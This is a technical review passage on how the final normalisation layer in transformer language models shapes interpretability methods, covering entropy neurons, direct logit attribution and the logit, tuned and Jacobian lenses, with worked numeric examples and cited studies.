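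Oddly, rotating the vectors nearly doubled the loss but left grammar almost intact. The grammar test had only 200 sentence pairs, and the pattern was different in models with RMSNorm. The experiment shows that vector length in the middle layers affects the output, but not that the model stores grammatical information in vector length. Changing the length there also changes the relative weight of everything later blocks add, which alone could cause the damage.

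Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes to detect truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment in seven models. Probes given only a vector's length did little better than guessing. But when the researchers pushed the vectors strongly towards one of these concepts, the generated text stayed more fluent if the vectors could grow by up to 20 percent than if their length was held fixed.

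They also report that length varies least between tokens after the last block, which would mean that the length of the raw final state could carry little information. This finding needs checking, because they may have measured the last entry of hidden_states, whose length in the Llama models would be nearly constant whatever the raw state looked like.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

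*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) gives the clearest case of a model using the final norm's divisor. A neuron here is one unit inside an MLP, which writes a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the unit's activation. In the last MLP of GPT-2 small, some neurons write unusually long vectors that have almost no direct effect on the relative scores of tokens. Because weight decay penalizes large weights, Stolfo and colleagues reasoned that these neurons must do something useful. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons, after the measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over tokens.

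GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, but about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the logits through the unembedding. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions. Their output lengthens the raw final state, so the final norm divides the whole state by a larger number. This shrinks all the relevant logits together, which makes the model less confident but rarely changes its top token.

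Suppose the raw final state is (3, 4, 0, 0), the gain is 1, and the unembedding ignores the last coordinate. Token A's logit is 5 times coordinate 2, and token B's is 5 times coordinate 1. An entropy neuron then adds (0, 0, 0, 10) to the state.

| | After the final norm | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) | 8.0 | 6.0 | 88% |
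| With the neuron | (0.54, 0.72, 0, 1.79) | 3.6 | 2.7 | 71% |

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activity and measured the change in loss over 25,600 tokens. They did this twice, once with the final norm working as usual and once with its divisor frozen at the original value. Freezing the divisor removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

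The neurons seem to act as a hedge against confident errors. One of them slightly raises the loss when GPT-2 small is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. This neuron is especially active when text repeats and the next token looks easy to predict. When Stolfo and colleagues suppressed its activity during such repetitions, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 percent.

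Baroni and colleagues later tested the mechanism by replacing every LayerNorm in GPT-2 with a version that divides by the same fixed number for all tokens, then fine-tuning the models to adapt. If entropy neurons work through the divisor, they should have no effect in the modified models. Removing the three strongest ones raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the modified version. The modified model also became overconfident, and the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53.

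Fine-tuning with the norms left in place also weakened the neurons, though it did not disable them. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the increase in overconfidence is too large for these neurons alone to explain. A per-token divisor is useful to GPT-2, but the models can learn to predict text nearly as well without one. GPT-2 XL's loss on web text was 2.505 without LayerNorm, compared with 2.480 for a copy fine-tuned in the usual way.

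Entropy neurons may be less relevant to the effects of post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions, and concluded that these neurons cannot explain why the two differ in confidence. That conclusion is not certain, because the paper compared the neurons' weights, and the same neuron could be more active in one model than in the other.

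These results are consistent with the claim that the final norm discards overall length. An entropy neuron lengthens the vector in only one direction, which changes the proportions between coordinates, and the final norm preserves those proportions. In the example, the neuron's effect appears in the normalised vector as a last coordinate of 1.79. However, a method that treats the final norm's divisor as fixed will wrongly attribute almost no effect to an entropy neuron, which matters when splitting logits by component.

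### Why the loss has no pull on the length

During training, the loss has a gradient at the raw final state, a vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. With a final norm in place, this gradient has no component along the state itself. The reason is that the loss is the same for every positive multiple α of h:

```
loss(α·h) = loss(h)
```

Since the left side doesn't change with α, its derivative with respect to α is zero. At α = 1, the chain rule gives that derivative as the dot product of the gradient with h:

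```
gradient · h = 0
```

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the state, and a small step against it turns the state without changing its length to first order. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) prove this for RMSNorm and LayerNorm with ε left out, in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*. The same equation explains the damping that McClendon and colleagues observed. If doubling h leaves the loss unchanged, a step of the same size from the doubled state changes the direction half as much, so the gradient there is half as large.

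Without a final norm, the unembedding reads h directly, and doubling h doubles every logit. For the usual training loss, Kanavalau and colleagues show that

```
gradient · h = (average logit, weighted by the model's probabilities) − (logit of the correct token)
```

If the correct token has the highest logit, the average must be lower, so the right side is negative and the loss falls as h grows longer. For example, if the correct token has a logit of 2 and the only other token has a logit of 0, the model gives the correct token a probability of 88 percent, for a loss of 0.127. Doubling the state raises the correct token's logit to 4 and lowers the loss to 0.018, although it adds no information about the text. The proof applies only when the model already ranks the correct token first. When the model ranks a wrong token first, a shorter state can lower the loss instead.

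Kanavalau and colleagues then trained small models, with 1 to 30 million parameters and eight blocks, on simple children's stories. They gradually replaced the norms with fixed multiplications during training. When they replaced the final norm too, the logits grew rapidly, as the equation predicts. Penalizing raw final states whose length differed from a fixed target largely stopped the growth.

| Norms removed (with the length penalty) | Loss compared with an ordinary model |
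|---|---|
| All except the final norm | 0.7 to 1.5% higher |
| All, including the final norm | 0.8 to 1.8% higher |

Removing the final norm was also less reliable, and Kanavalau and colleagues left an outlier run out of the average for one model size. The runs used no weight decay, and weight decay might have restrained the growth in a more typical setup. But the researchers also fine-tuned the much larger GPT-2 XL without any norms, using the same penalty, and its loss on web text was 2.531, versus 2.480 with norms.

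In an ordinary model, the loss does not directly favour any particular length for the raw final state. The length depends on how the contributions add up and on other forces in training, such as weight decay. McClendon and colleagues continued training from a checkpoint near the peak of activation size, with and without weight decay, at the same learning rate. The typical size of a coordinate kept rising without weight decay and fell by 11 percent with it. Two models that predict equally well can therefore have raw final states of very different lengths, and a longer state does not by itself show that a model is more confident.

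## Why are contributions to a prediction measured before the norm?

Researchers often use direct logit attribution to find out which parts of a model produced a prediction. This method splits a token's logit into one amount for each part. The split has to start from the raw final state, which is the sum of all the parts' outputs. The final norm rescales that sum as a whole, so normalising each output separately gives vectors that no longer add up to the unembedding's input.

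### Splitting a logit into shares

Suppose the raw final state is the sum of two outputs, a = (3, 0, 0, 0) and b = (0, 4, 0, 0), and the final norm is an RMSNorm with gain 1. The root mean square of the sum is 2.5.

| | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the norm | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 0, 0) |
| Each normalised separately | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 0, 0) |
| Each divided by 2.5 | (1.2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1.6, 0, 0) | (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) |

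The model's real output is (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). Normalising a and b separately doesn't add up to this, because it divides a by 1.5 and b by 2. It also hides how much each part wrote, since an output of (0.03, 0, 0, 0), a hundredth of the length of a, would also become (2, 0, 0, 0). Dividing both outputs by 2.5, the divisor the model used for their sum, keeps their proportions and makes them add up exactly to the model's output.

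Direct logit attribution does this for every component, meaning anything that adds a vector to the stream. A researcher runs the model once, saves each component's output c for the token of interest, saves the final norm's divisor s, and computes

```
share of c in the logit of token t = w_t · (g ⊙ c) / s
```

Here w_t is the token's row in the unembedding, g is the gain, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. If a token's row is (1, 1, 0, 0), its logit in the example is 2.8, of which 1.2 comes from a and 1.6 from b.

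LayerNorm needs two more steps. The researcher first subtracts each component's mean, which works because the components' means add up to the mean of the whole state. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) uses this subtraction to divide the output of a two-layer model among its embedding, two attention sublayers and two MLPs. The researcher then keeps the norm's bias as a separate term, because it adds a constant to each logit that doesn't come from any component.

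Splitting the difference between two tokens' logits is often more useful, because only differences affect the probabilities. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) does this for one prediction. The exact difference is 4.31 logits, and the shares add up to 4.35. With a fixed divisor the sum should be exact, so the extra 0.04 is probably rounding. The final layer's share is only 0.7. When the paper splits that share further, into learned directions with a recognisable meaning, those related to verifying and checking contribute 3.5, but others offset most of it.

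Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build a theory on the same sum in *Diversity of Transformer Layers*. They treat each layer's share of the logits as a separate prediction and argue that additional layers improve a model only if their predictions differ from those of the other layers. But a layer's share isn't what it would predict alone, because the norm divides it by a value computed from the sum of all the layers' outputs.

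### A share is not the effect of removal

The divisor of 2.5 in the example depends on both a and b. If a researcher removes b and keeps the divisor fixed, coordinate 1 stays at 1.2. But the model would compute a new divisor, 1.5, and coordinate 1 would rise to 2. The table compares b's share with its effect, which is the logit with b minus the logit without it.

| Token's row in the unembedding | Logit | Share of b | Logit without b | Effect of b |
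|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.2 | 0 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

For the first token, b has no share of the logit, but its presence lowers the logit by 0.8 because it lengthens the state, as an entropy neuron does. For the third token, b's effect is half its share. The effects of a and b on that token are 0.8 each, so they add up to 1.6, whereas the shares add up to the full 2.8.

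*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) splits the effect of any change to the raw state into a direct term and an indirect term. The direct term is the change divided by the original divisor. The indirect term comes from the new divisor, which rescales everything that remains. Removing b changes the third token's logit by −1.6 directly and by +0.8 indirectly.

A component's share of a logit differs most from the effect of removing it when the component points the same way as the rest of the stream. Suppose the state (3, 4, 0, 0) is the sum of (2.7, 3.6, 0, 0) and (0.3, 0.4, 0, 0). The second vector accounts for a tenth of every logit, but removing it only shortens the state, and the final norm cancels that change. *READ* (2026), which explains the decisions of video models, argues that such a contribution should get no credit. It finds that 32 to 44 percent of the classifier's readout direction lies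 along the stream itself, where a small change has no effect.

The gradient of the logit is an alternative that ignores changes in length, but when taken at the final state it describes only small changes. In *READ*'s model, a typical block moves the stream by 24 percent of its length, and the first block moves it by 97 percent. *READ* therefore averages the gradient along the path from the stream before a block to the stream after it. For a normalised logit, this credits each block with the change in the logit when the block's output is added to the stream.

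Those amounts also add up, but they depend on the order of addition. In the example, the third token's logit is 2.0 after a is added and 2.8 after b is added too, so b's amount is 0.8. If b were added first, its amount would be 2.0. Shares don't depend on the order, because every component is divided by the same number, which is computed from the finished sum.

### How far the divisor moves in real models

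The indirect term can matter even when the divisor barely moves, because it multiplies the whole logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the change in a logit when a researcher replaces the output of an attention head, one of the units whose outputs add up to an attention sublayer's output. If no later component responds,

```
change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in the head's share)
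```

where S is the divisor before the replacement and S′ the divisor after it. As an invented example, suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's share is 0.5, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 · 15 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.21. The head appears to matter less than half as much as its share suggests, although the divisor moved by only 2 percent.

Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair, in which the rest of a model compensates for a missing component. They estimate that the final norm's divisor may account for about 30 percent of this compensation, although they had expected attention heads and MLPs to do nearly all of it. The output of a head that contributes strongly to the right answer tends to point along the residual stream, so removing it shortens the raw final state. The norm then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges all the remaining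 logits.

How often the norm's divisor shrinks depends on what replaces the head's output. In one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2 percent of tokens where the head's share was largest. When they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, the divisor shrank for 91 percent of these tokens. It shrank for 99 percent when they used the head's average output, and for all of them when they used zeros.

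Replacing another last-layer head's output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had a positive share. In Pythia-160M, a block's attention and MLP read the same input, so only the final norm could have caused the increase. Researchers who measure a head's importance by removing it should therefore avoid zeros, or at least record the norm's divisor.

The rescaling is a smaller problem when comparing components within a single prediction, because they all share one divisor and it cannot change the order of their shares. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks it as the mildest of three errors in measures of this kind, after the effects of later attention heads and later MLPs on a head's output. But the divisor varies between tokens, so a component may have a larger share at one token than at another because the hidden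 state is shorter, not because the component's output is larger.

To compare texts, one can measure the divisor's influence instead of fixing it. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* does this in small models that infer a hidden cause from its observed effects. When a second effect agrees with the first, the log-odds of the cause grow by some factor, which the paper splits into one part for what the components write and one for the divisor. If the components write twice as much evidence but the divisor's part is 0.8, the log-odds grow by a factor of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

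### An early check in GPT-2

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested whether ignoring the norm had misled them. They prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. They measured a component's contribution by multiplying its output by the unembedding, without dividing by anything. They called this the logit lens, a name more often used for decoding a whole state.

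Hanna and colleagues then measured direct effects with path patching, which changes a component's input to the logits while leaving its input to all other components unchanged. They replaced the component's output with its output on a sentence whose start year ended in 01, let the final norm run as usual, and recorded how the logits of the possible end years changed. For the most important neurons in one late MLP, singly and together, the results were essentially identical to the first results except in magnitude. They report that all their other results of this kind also held up.

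The same study shows the larger limitation of direct measures, which is that even with a correct divisor they omit a component's effects through later layers. MLP 8 is one of four late MLPs that matter for the task. Replacing its direct contribution to the logits lowered performance by 14 percent, while replacing its contribution through later MLPs lowered it by 39 percent. For MLP 10, the figures were 56 and 16 percent. Direct logit attribution would therefore describe MLP 10 fairly well but understate MLP 8.

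### GPT-2 models without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues put a number on the error and then removed its source. They compared two quantities for each attention head in GPT-2 small. The direct effect is the change in the correct token's logit when they subtract the head's output c from the raw final state r and run the final norm again. Direct logit attribution keeps the divisor from the original run:

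```
DE(c)  = [LN(r) − LN(r − c)] · w_t
DLA(c) = LN_fixed(c) · w_t
error  = average of |DLA − DE| / average of |DE|
```

Across 1,000 text sequences of 512 tokens each, the error was 49 percent (95 percent confidence interval 30 to 66), so the attribution was off by about half the size of a typical effect. The error was 58 percent in a copy of the model fine-tuned with its norms in place, and zero in the copy without LayerNorm.

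With a fixed divisor, subtracting a component changes the logit by exactly that component's share, so the two formulas are the same and the error must be zero. The size of the error in the original model is the informative result.

The 49 percent figure is consistent with the result from Hanna and colleagues. They compared patterns across end years, and a wrong scale doesn't change a pattern. They also focused on components that mattered to the task and replaced their outputs instead of subtracting them, which usually changes the state's length less. Baroni and colleagues averaged over all heads, including any that write little about the correct token but still lengthen the state.

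Baroni and colleagues' figure also applies to the logit of a single token. Rescaling multiplies the whole logit, including any amount shared by every token in the vocabulary, but that shared amount cancels in the difference between two tokens' logits. The error for logit differences could therefore be quite different, and they do not report it.

Removing all the norms at once broke the model beyond repair, so Baroni and colleagues removed them one at a time during fine-tuning, fixing each norm's divisor at its current average over tokens. They started with the norms before the MLPs, then removed those for attention's queries and keys, then those for its values, and lastly the final norm. In GPT-2 small, the removals came two or three training steps apart, between steps 20 and 104 of 300, and each step covered about half a million tokens.

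They also penalized differences between tokens in the standard deviation of the raw final state, because a fixed divisor suits every token only if the states are about equally long. An early version without this penalty worked for GPT-2 small but not for the larger models. The whole procedure took from 1.5 GPU hours for GPT-2 small to 26 for GPT-2 XL.

The table compares the models' loss on web text. The last column gives the extra loss on a filtered set of more varied text, relative to the better of the other two versions.

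| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with norms | Fine-tuned without norms | Extra loss on varied text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. The filter in the last column also matters, because GPT-2 XL without norms had an average loss of 130 on the unfiltered texts. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Three of the 10,000 texts caused the high average. They contained characters such as tabs and form feeds in combinations that the fine-tuning data lacked, and the model assigned almost no probability to the tokens that followed. This probably happened because, without a final norm, nothing limits the size of the logits.

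An attribution that is exact in one of these models is not exact for ordinary GPT-2, because fine-tuning without norms changes the internals. The first token loses its unusually long vector, and the proportion of attention heads that give that token at least 30 percent of their attention falls from 55 to 45 percent. Baroni and colleagues recommend caution when using the modified models as substitutes for the originals.

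Attribution patching did not become more accurate. This method estimates the result of activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run into another. It multiplies the difference between the two vectors by the gradient of the output, which avoids rerunning the model for every vector. Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused much of the error, because a norm makes the gradient vanish in the direction of the residual stream vector.

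Baroni and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small with 480 prompts that ask the model to complete a sentence with the right person's name. They patched the stream before each block and measured how much removing LayerNorm reduced the estimation error. The average reduction across layers was −0.026, meaning the error rose slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.082. An estimate for an early block passes through many attention sublayers and MLPs, which are also nonlinear. In direct logit attribution, the final norm is the only nonlinear step, so removing the norms makes it exact.

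### What is exact after the norm

A researcher can set a logit to a chosen value more easily by editing the normalised final state than the raw one, because the norm rescales the result of any edit to the raw state. Only a matrix multiplication lies between the normalised state and the logits, so adding a vector v to that state changes the logit of token t by exactly w_t · v.

Ruscio and Thompson use this to ask whether a model that gives a wrong answer would have chosen the right one with more support for it. They call the component of the normalised final state y along the correct token's row its answer support. If u is that row scaled to length 1, the support is y · u. They then replace it with a target T:

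```
y_new = y + (T − y · u) · u
```

The main target is the median support over the questions the model answers correctly. After the edit, the correct token's logit is exactly T times the length of its row.

Suppose y is (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0), the correct token's row is (2, 0, 0, 0), and the strongest competitor's row is (1, 2, 0, 0). The support is 1.2.

| Target T | Edited state | Logit of the correct token | Logit of the competitor |
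|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 2 | (2, 1.6, 0, 0) | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 4 | (4, 1.6, 0, 0) | 8.0 | 7.2 |

The competitor's logit rises too because the two rows overlap. With a target of 2, the competitor stays ahead by 1.2. Ruscio and Thompson call this lead the excess and compute it before making the edit:

```
excess = (competitor's logit) + (T − y · u) · (u · w_competitor) − T · |w_correct|
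```

If the excess is positive, the edit must fail. If it is negative, the correct token overtakes this competitor, though a third token may still rank first.

The example also shows that such an edit can create a state that RMSNorm could not output from any raw final state. With four coordinates and a gain of 1, RMSNorm always returns a vector of length 2, but the edited state (2, 1.6, 0, 0) has length 2.56. To bring coordinate 1 to 2 by editing the raw state, a researcher would have to set the other coordinates to zero.

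In the eight models that Ruscio and Thompson originally studied, raising the support made the correct first token win in most failures. Moving the state equally far in a random direction worked in at most 0.6 percent of cases, and adjusting only the competitor's support worked in 2.6 to 7.6 percent. The excess was positive for 7.3 to 16.4 percent of failures, and none of those recovered. Among the rest, at most four failures per model did not recover. Recovery varied more across the five Qwen3 models, from 47 percent in the smallest to 85 percent in the largest.

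These results show that with typical answer support, the model would usually have selected the right first token. They don't show that weak support caused the error, since a large enough push towards the correct token can overcome many different problems. The edit isn't a way to correct a model either, because it requires knowing the answer. The near-perfect predictions of the excess follow from the formula, so they confirm the calculation but don't test a theory of why models fail.

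Linearity after the norm also means that a token's average logit over many prompts equals the logit computed from the average normalised state. Ruscio and Thompson use this to separate a model's general preference between two tokens from what a particular question adds. In 67 to 82 percent of failures, the average state already favoured the wrong token, and such preferences tended to follow token frequency. But removing the direction associated with frequency corrected only 1.7 to 5.4 percent of failures.

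An edit to the normalised final state directly affects only the current token's logits, because no attention sublayer or MLP reads that state. The edit can change the rest of the answer only through the token the model emits. When Ruscio and Thompson applied the edit during generation, the first token was right in 83 to 93 percent of failures, but the full answer was correct in only 31 to 38 percent.

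## How is an earlier state decoded into words?

The unembedding accepts any vector with d coordinates, so a researcher can also apply it to a state from the middle of the model. The usual way to do this is the logit lens, which treats the raw state after block l as if it were the raw final state:

```
logits_l = W_U · FinalNorm(h_l)
```

Repeating this for every layer gives one ranking of the vocabulary per layer, from which a researcher can see how the prediction develops.

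The final norm has to run exactly once. A raw state has not been through it yet, and training fitted the unembedding to vectors that have. Suppose a model has only two tokens and a gain of 1, token A's logit is coordinate 1, and token B's logit is coordinate 2. These three states differ only in length:

| Raw state | Probability of B without the norm | Probability of B with the norm |
|---|---|---|
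| (0.3, 0.4, 0, 0) | 52% | 60% |
| (3, 4, 0, 0) | 73% | 60% |
| (30, 40, 0, 0) | over 99.9% | 60% |

The residual stream tends to grow with depth, so a lens without the final norm would show rising confidence even if the state never changed direction. Omitting the norm also omits its gain, which can change how the tokens rank. If the library has already normalised the last entry of `hidden_states`, that entry needs only the unembedding, because a second norm would apply the gain twice.

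### The 2020 version left out the gain

The method comes from nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), which applied it to GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 blocks. The earliest layers often decoded to nonsense and later ones to words of the right part of speech, with a good guess often appearing by the middle of the model. After "an aut" in one text, an intermediate layer's top guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". In another text, the model had to repeat the word "plasma" from an earlier sentence, and it became the top guess only in the last few layers.

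According to nostalgebraist, these readings used block outputs "after layer norm, but before the learned point-wise transformation", which is presumably the gain and bias. Later definitions usually apply the complete final norm. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) and *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) both define the lens this way.

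Including the norm's gain can change the top token. For example, RMSNorm without the gain scales the raw state (3, 4, 0, 0) to (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). If token A's logit is coordinate 1 and token B's is 1.2 times coordinate 2, A's logit is 1.2 and B's is 1.92. A gain of (2, 1, 1, 1) raises A's logit to 2.4 and leaves B's at 1.92, so A becomes the top token. At the last layer, the lens matches the model's own logits only if it applies the complete norm, including the gain.

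### What the logit lens assumes

The model's actual logits depend on the state after block l and on everything that later blocks add to it:

```
logits = W_U · FinalNorm(h_l + (a_{l+1} + m_{l+1}) + … + (a_L + m_L))
```

As Belrose and colleagues point out, the logit lens is this formula with the output of every later block set to zero. It gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped those blocks. But the model never skips them in training, so applying the unembedding to an intermediate state isn't guaranteed to give a meaningful prediction.

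An intermediate state can differ from a raw final state in several ways, and the norm corrects only one of them.

| Difference from a raw final state | Effect on the logit lens | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Its length is different | None, because the norm cancels it | Nothing needed |
| It lacks a vector that later blocks add in every text | The same tokens score too high or too low everywhere | Adding a constant vector |
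| Its coordinates have different typical sizes | The gain gives some coordinates too much or too little weight | A separate factor for each coordinate |
| It represents the same information in other directions | The state decodes to unrelated tokens | A full matrix |

For the second row, suppose an intermediate state is (3, 4, 0, 0) and later blocks add about (0, −3, 3, 0) for any input text. The lens then consistently overrates tokens whose logits increase with coordinate 2. For the third row, suppose coordinate 1 is usually a quarter as large as coordinate 2 in raw final states, and a gain of (4, 1, 1, 1) compensates for this. The lens still multiplies coordinate 1 by 4 at an earlier layer where the two coordinates are equally large.

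The problem in the last row is the most fundamental. nostalgebraist imagines a model in which every layer first rotates its vector arbitrarily. It could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2, but applying the unembedding to its intermediate states would give meaningless results. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why this mostly doesn't happen in real models. Each block adds to the stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep information in the same directions, and weight decay favours many small changes spread over the layers.

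These reasons make a shared set of directions plausible but don't guarantee it. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens often failed on models released after GPT-2. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers, instead of a plausible next word.

They also measured how strongly the lens systematically favours some tokens. For each layer, they averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and computed the KL divergence between that average and the same average for the model's final output. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differ by only 0.0068 bits from those of Pythia 12B, a model about 75 times larger. Belrose and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't interpret the layers as step-by-step updates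 to a belief, since a rational reasoner's beliefs would not shift in a predictable direction.

Their evidence for changing directions comes from covariance matrices, which record how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates with extreme variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison between layers. With those two removed, the matrices still become steadily less similar as the distance between layers grows, and the final layer's matrix often differs sharply from those before it. This evidence doesn't separate the effect of the gain from that of changing directions. Running the lens with and without the gain at every layer would be a first step toward separating them.

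### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct all three remaining errors at once by training a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l for each layer:

```
tuned lens:  logits_l = W_U · FinalNorm(A_l · h_l + b_l)
```

The vector b_l stands in for what later blocks add on average, and the matrix translates the directions of layer l into those of the final layer. Training starts with A_l as the identity matrix and b_l at zero, which is the ordinary logit lens. It then minimises the KL divergence between the model's final probabilities p and the lens's probabilities q_l, averaged over many tokens:

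```
minimise the average of  Σ_v p(v) · log( p(v) / q_l(v) )
```

The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the word that follows in the text, so training does not reward it for learning facts about language that the model lacks. Training ran for 250 steps, or about 66 million tokens, and a full set of lenses took less than an hour to train on a machine with eight GPUs.

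The learned map acts before the final norm, and its input must be a raw state because the map adds a constant vector, b_l, whose weight relative to the state depends on the state's length. Suppose A_l is the identity, b_l is (0, 5, 0, 0), and the gain is 1.

| State given to the lens | After the map | After the final norm |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 5, 0, 0) | (1.03, 1.71, 0, 0) |
| (30, 0, 0, 0) | (30, 5, 0, 0) | (1.97, 0.33, 0, 0) |

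The logit lens decodes both states identically, but the tuned lens doesn't. If a researcher normalised the states first, both would become (2, 0, 0, 0), and the lens would combine them with b_l in a proportion that didn't occur in training.

When the map comes before the final norm, the unembedding always receives the norm's output, but the norm cancels any overall scaling that the map learns. The map can therefore change the lens's confidence only by changing the direction of its output. A map placed after the norm would feed the unembedding directly, so it could also change confidence by scaling its output.

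In the 2023 tests, on models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens consistently predicted the next token better than the logit lens, with much less systematic bias. A lens trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers too. Moving it increased the loss more when the layers' covariance matrices differed more (rank correlation −0.78 between loss and similarity), which supports the idea that drifting directions cause much of the logit lens's error. Lenses also still worked after the model was fine-tuned. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B matched the output of Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, almost as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

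To test whether the lens uses the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that most affect the lens's output. They then erased each direction from the layer 18 states of Pythia 410M by setting the component along it to its average value. Directions with a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

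Belrose and colleagues used the layer-by-layer predictions of Pythia 12B to detect prompts with a malicious instruction added. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, but a simpler method, which measures how unusual a middle-layer state is, did at least as well on all but one task.

### The Jacobian lens

A lens trained to match the model's final prediction may produce the answer too early, because that prediction can be easy to guess from an intermediate state that represents something else. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the Jacobian lens, which derives its map from cause and effect within the model by measuring how small changes to a state at layer l change the raw final state.

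These effects form a matrix called a Jacobian. If raising coordinate 3 of the earlier state by 0.01 raises coordinate 1 of the final state by 0.02, the matrix has a 2 in row 1, column 3. Gurnee and colleagues compute it for the final states of the same token and all later tokens, then average over positions and over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. The result is one matrix J_l per layer:

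```
Jacobian lens:  logits_l = W_U · FinalNorm(J_l · h_l)
```

The average captures what a state tends to make the model say, now or later, not just its effect in one text. Setting J_l to the identity gives the logit lens.

Like the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens applies the final norm once, after its map. Unlike the tuned lens, it adds no constant vector, so doubling h_l doubles J_l · h_l, and the norm cancels the change. The lens's output therefore depends only on the direction of h_l. The derivative excludes the final norm. If it included the norm, it would lose any effect along the final state itself and give more weight to tokens whose final states have small magnitude.

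The stream's length could still affect the matrix indirectly, because the norms inside later blocks make them less sensitive when the stream is longer. Gurnee and colleagues found that a few extreme values sometimes dominate the individual Jacobians, and they considered excluding positions with unusually long states. Leaving out the first several tokens brought no meaningful improvement. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model they studied, they stopped the derivative one block before the end because including the last block sometimes added noise.

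Each token also has its own direction at layer l, which is its row of W_U · J_l. The dot product of this row with h_l gives the token's score before division by the norm's divisor, which is the same for every token. With RMSNorm, these dot products rank tokens exactly as the full lens does once the researcher folds the gain into W_U.

### Does the model use what the lens reads?

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by editing the raw stream. In one test, they prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens output at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then measured how much of the state lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and let the model continue. The answer changed from 8 to 6.

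On 50 questions with such an unstated intermediate step, the exchange produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8", so Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers' own directions. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the concept before it has the answer.

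Gurnee and colleagues also ran a test with directions found without the lens. For each intermediate concept, they averaged the states from prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all concepts. They split the resulting vector into a sum of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The sum explained roughly 10 to 15 percent of the vector's variance.

| Part exchanged | Answer follows the new concept |
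|---|---|
| The tokens' own lens directions | 60% |
| The part made of lens directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 6% |

Most of the causal effect thus comes from a small part of the vector, and the rest acts mainly by changing that part in later layers.

Finding a word in the lens doesn't show that the model is using it for the task. When a prompt contained a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answers to questions about the language, and when asked for a famous author in that language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

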